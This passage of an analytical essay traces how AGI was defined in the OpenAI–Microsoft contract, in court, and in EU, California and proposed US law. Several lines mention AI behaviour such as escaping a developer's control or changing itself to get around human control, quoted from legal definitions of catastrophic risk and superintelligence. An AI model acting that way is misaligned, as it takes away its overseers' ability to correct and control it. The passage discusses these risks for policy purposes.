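The companies renegotiated in 2023 and added a financial test. In December 2024, The Information reported on documents that OpenAI had given to investors. Willison quotes a summary of the report, according to which OpenAI would achieve AGI only when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. The Decoder, covering the same report, described this profit requirement as an addition to the charter's definition.

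Futurism gives the figure as roughly $92 billion and calls the threshold "sufficient AGI". Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) reports that Microsoft's planning documents from early 2023 give the same figure as a target return on its investments of about $13 billion. The documents, which came out at the Musk trial, support the size of the reported figure but don't establish how the contract worded the test.

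The profit test is a very poor definition of general intelligence. A narrow system might earn $100 billion by discovering a few blockbuster drugs, while a fully general one might earn nothing because its owner gave it away. But the test makes sense as investor protection, because it would keep OpenAI from ending Microsoft's rights before Microsoft had been paid.

The profit-based definition was also less objective than a sum of money suggests. Fletcher and Khan ask what it means for an AGI to "generate" a profit, and whether the AI itself has to create new economic value. The reported wording is even harder to apply because it requires only the *ability* to generate the profit. The companies could therefore have disagreed about a sales forecast even if they agreed about everything the system could do.

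#### The expert panel and the end of the clause

In October 2025 Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models and products would now last until 2032, even after AGI, so a declaration could no longer cut it off from them. But three other arrangements still depended on AGI:

- Microsoft's exclusive rights would last only until AGI.
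- The agreement to share revenue would end when the panel verified AGI.
- Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end at the same point, or in 2030 if that came first.

A panel was a sensible way to keep OpenAI from judging its own claim, but the announcement included no criteria for the panel to use. Five experts who favoured different definitions could have agreed about everything Astra can do and still split three to two on whether it was an AGI.

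Fletcher and Khan suggest that a contractual threshold may reward delay and vagueness about what a system can do. That was probably true for Microsoft, which benefited as long as nobody verified that AGI had been reached, but the clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early. Both companies had a financial interest in the answer to what was supposed to be a technical question.

The arrangement lasted six months. In February 2026, the companies said jointly that the contract's definition and process had not changed. On 27 April, OpenAI (2026) announced an amended agreement that made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, and Willison concluded that the clause was no longer in force.

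According to a press report quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026), Brockman confirmed in September that the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept". If OpenAI had formally declared AGI in March, experts would have had to rule on it, and a great deal of money would have depended on their answer. By September, Brockman could announce the AGI era without affecting the contract.

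#### AGI in court

According to Fletcher and Khan, Musk claimed in a 2024 court filing that GPT-4 and two of its successors were already a form of AGI. If a court had agreed, Microsoft's licence might not have covered those models.

In a court filing in its own defence, OpenAI (2025) described AGI more loosely, as "artificial intelligence with the ability to outperform humans", without mentioning autonomy, breadth or paid work. Taken literally, that description would include the chess computer Deep Blue. It was probably a summary for the judge rather than a new definition, but lawyers can still argue about its wording.

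The trial did not address the issue. The Information's *AGI Is the Elephant in the Musk v. OpenAI Courtroom* reports that the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, told jurors that "this isn't a technical case". She kept both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI because the question was whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust.

The term still matters to how OpenAI makes decisions. According to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), the agreements that allowed OpenAI's 2025 restructuring require the for-profit company to consider only OpenAI's mission when it makes decisions about safety and security. The mission is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. Read very literally, the mission would not cover a model that was dangerous but not an AGI. A reasonable official would reject that reading, but wording that named dangerous systems directly would not depend on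 the official's judgment.

### What do laws define?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, regulates "general-purpose AI models", a different concept from AGI despite the similar name. The Act defines such a model as one that shows "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many other systems or products. The definition doesn't compare the model's abilities with people's. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest that a model will usually qualify if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can produce text, speech, images or video. Training for ordinary chatbots from 2023 already took well over that number of operations.

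The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning models whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It presumes that a model has such abilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Because the Act compares models with each other rather than with people, a model could meet this definition even if every model were far below the human level.

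The legal category of "general-purpose AI model" is much wider than AGI, but it might leave out an AGI. The definition excludes models used only for research or development before they go on the market, so it might not cover an AGI that a company built and kept for its own research.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, also does not use the term AGI. It covers "frontier models", which are trained using more than 10^26 operations. It defines "catastrophic risk" as the risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve particular model behavior, such as giving expert-level help in making a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control.

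In the same month, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that comes closer to defining AGI, though it uses the term "artificial superintelligence". To qualify, an AI must be able to work autonomously for long periods towards broad objectives, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could get around human control. Because the AI only has to match people in those domains, not exceed them, the definition includes systems that most researchers would call AGI.

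The bill also covers AI that someone could "easily" modify to have these properties. This is a good answer to the problem with Aguirre's definition, because a company could not escape the law by selling a powerful model without the few lines of code that make it an agent. But a court would have to decide what counts as easy, and that would change as programming tools improved.

### The case for a common label

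People can prepare for something without defining it exactly. Epidemiologists disagree about when an outbreak becomes a pandemic, but governments still plan for pandemics, and the word is far better for warning the public than a list of viruses and infection rates. People can likewise use "AGI" to warn voters who will never read a company's safety framework.

Sarma and colleagues compare planning for AGI with military planning, in which officials prepare for dangerous situations without first agreeing how likely those situations are. They recommend combining this broad planning with concrete triggers. For instance, governments that expect AGI to take decades should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects on its own, or if it has automated more than half of AI research.

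People who use the same label can also plan for different things without noticing. Sarma and colleagues cite exercises from 2024 in which participants role-played a response to AGI. Their recommendations varied greatly with how they defined it and how much time they thought they had. For example, one minister might expect a better chatbot and plan to retrain office workers, while another might expect a machine that designs its own successors and focus on who can switch it off.

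In November 2026, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Brockman called for limits on superintelligence. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they want AI companies to agree how intelligent their systems may become and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The broad term "superintelligence" makes the proposal easy to explain and support. But to carry it out, the companies would need to agree on a way to measure each step before any of them had a model close to the limit.

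The best reason to keep a broad term is that specific thresholds can miss dangers nobody has foreseen. The more kinds of task a system can do, the harder it is to list in advance every way it could cause harm. Breadth is therefore itself a reason for caution, even when a model has shown none of the dangerous abilities it was tested for.
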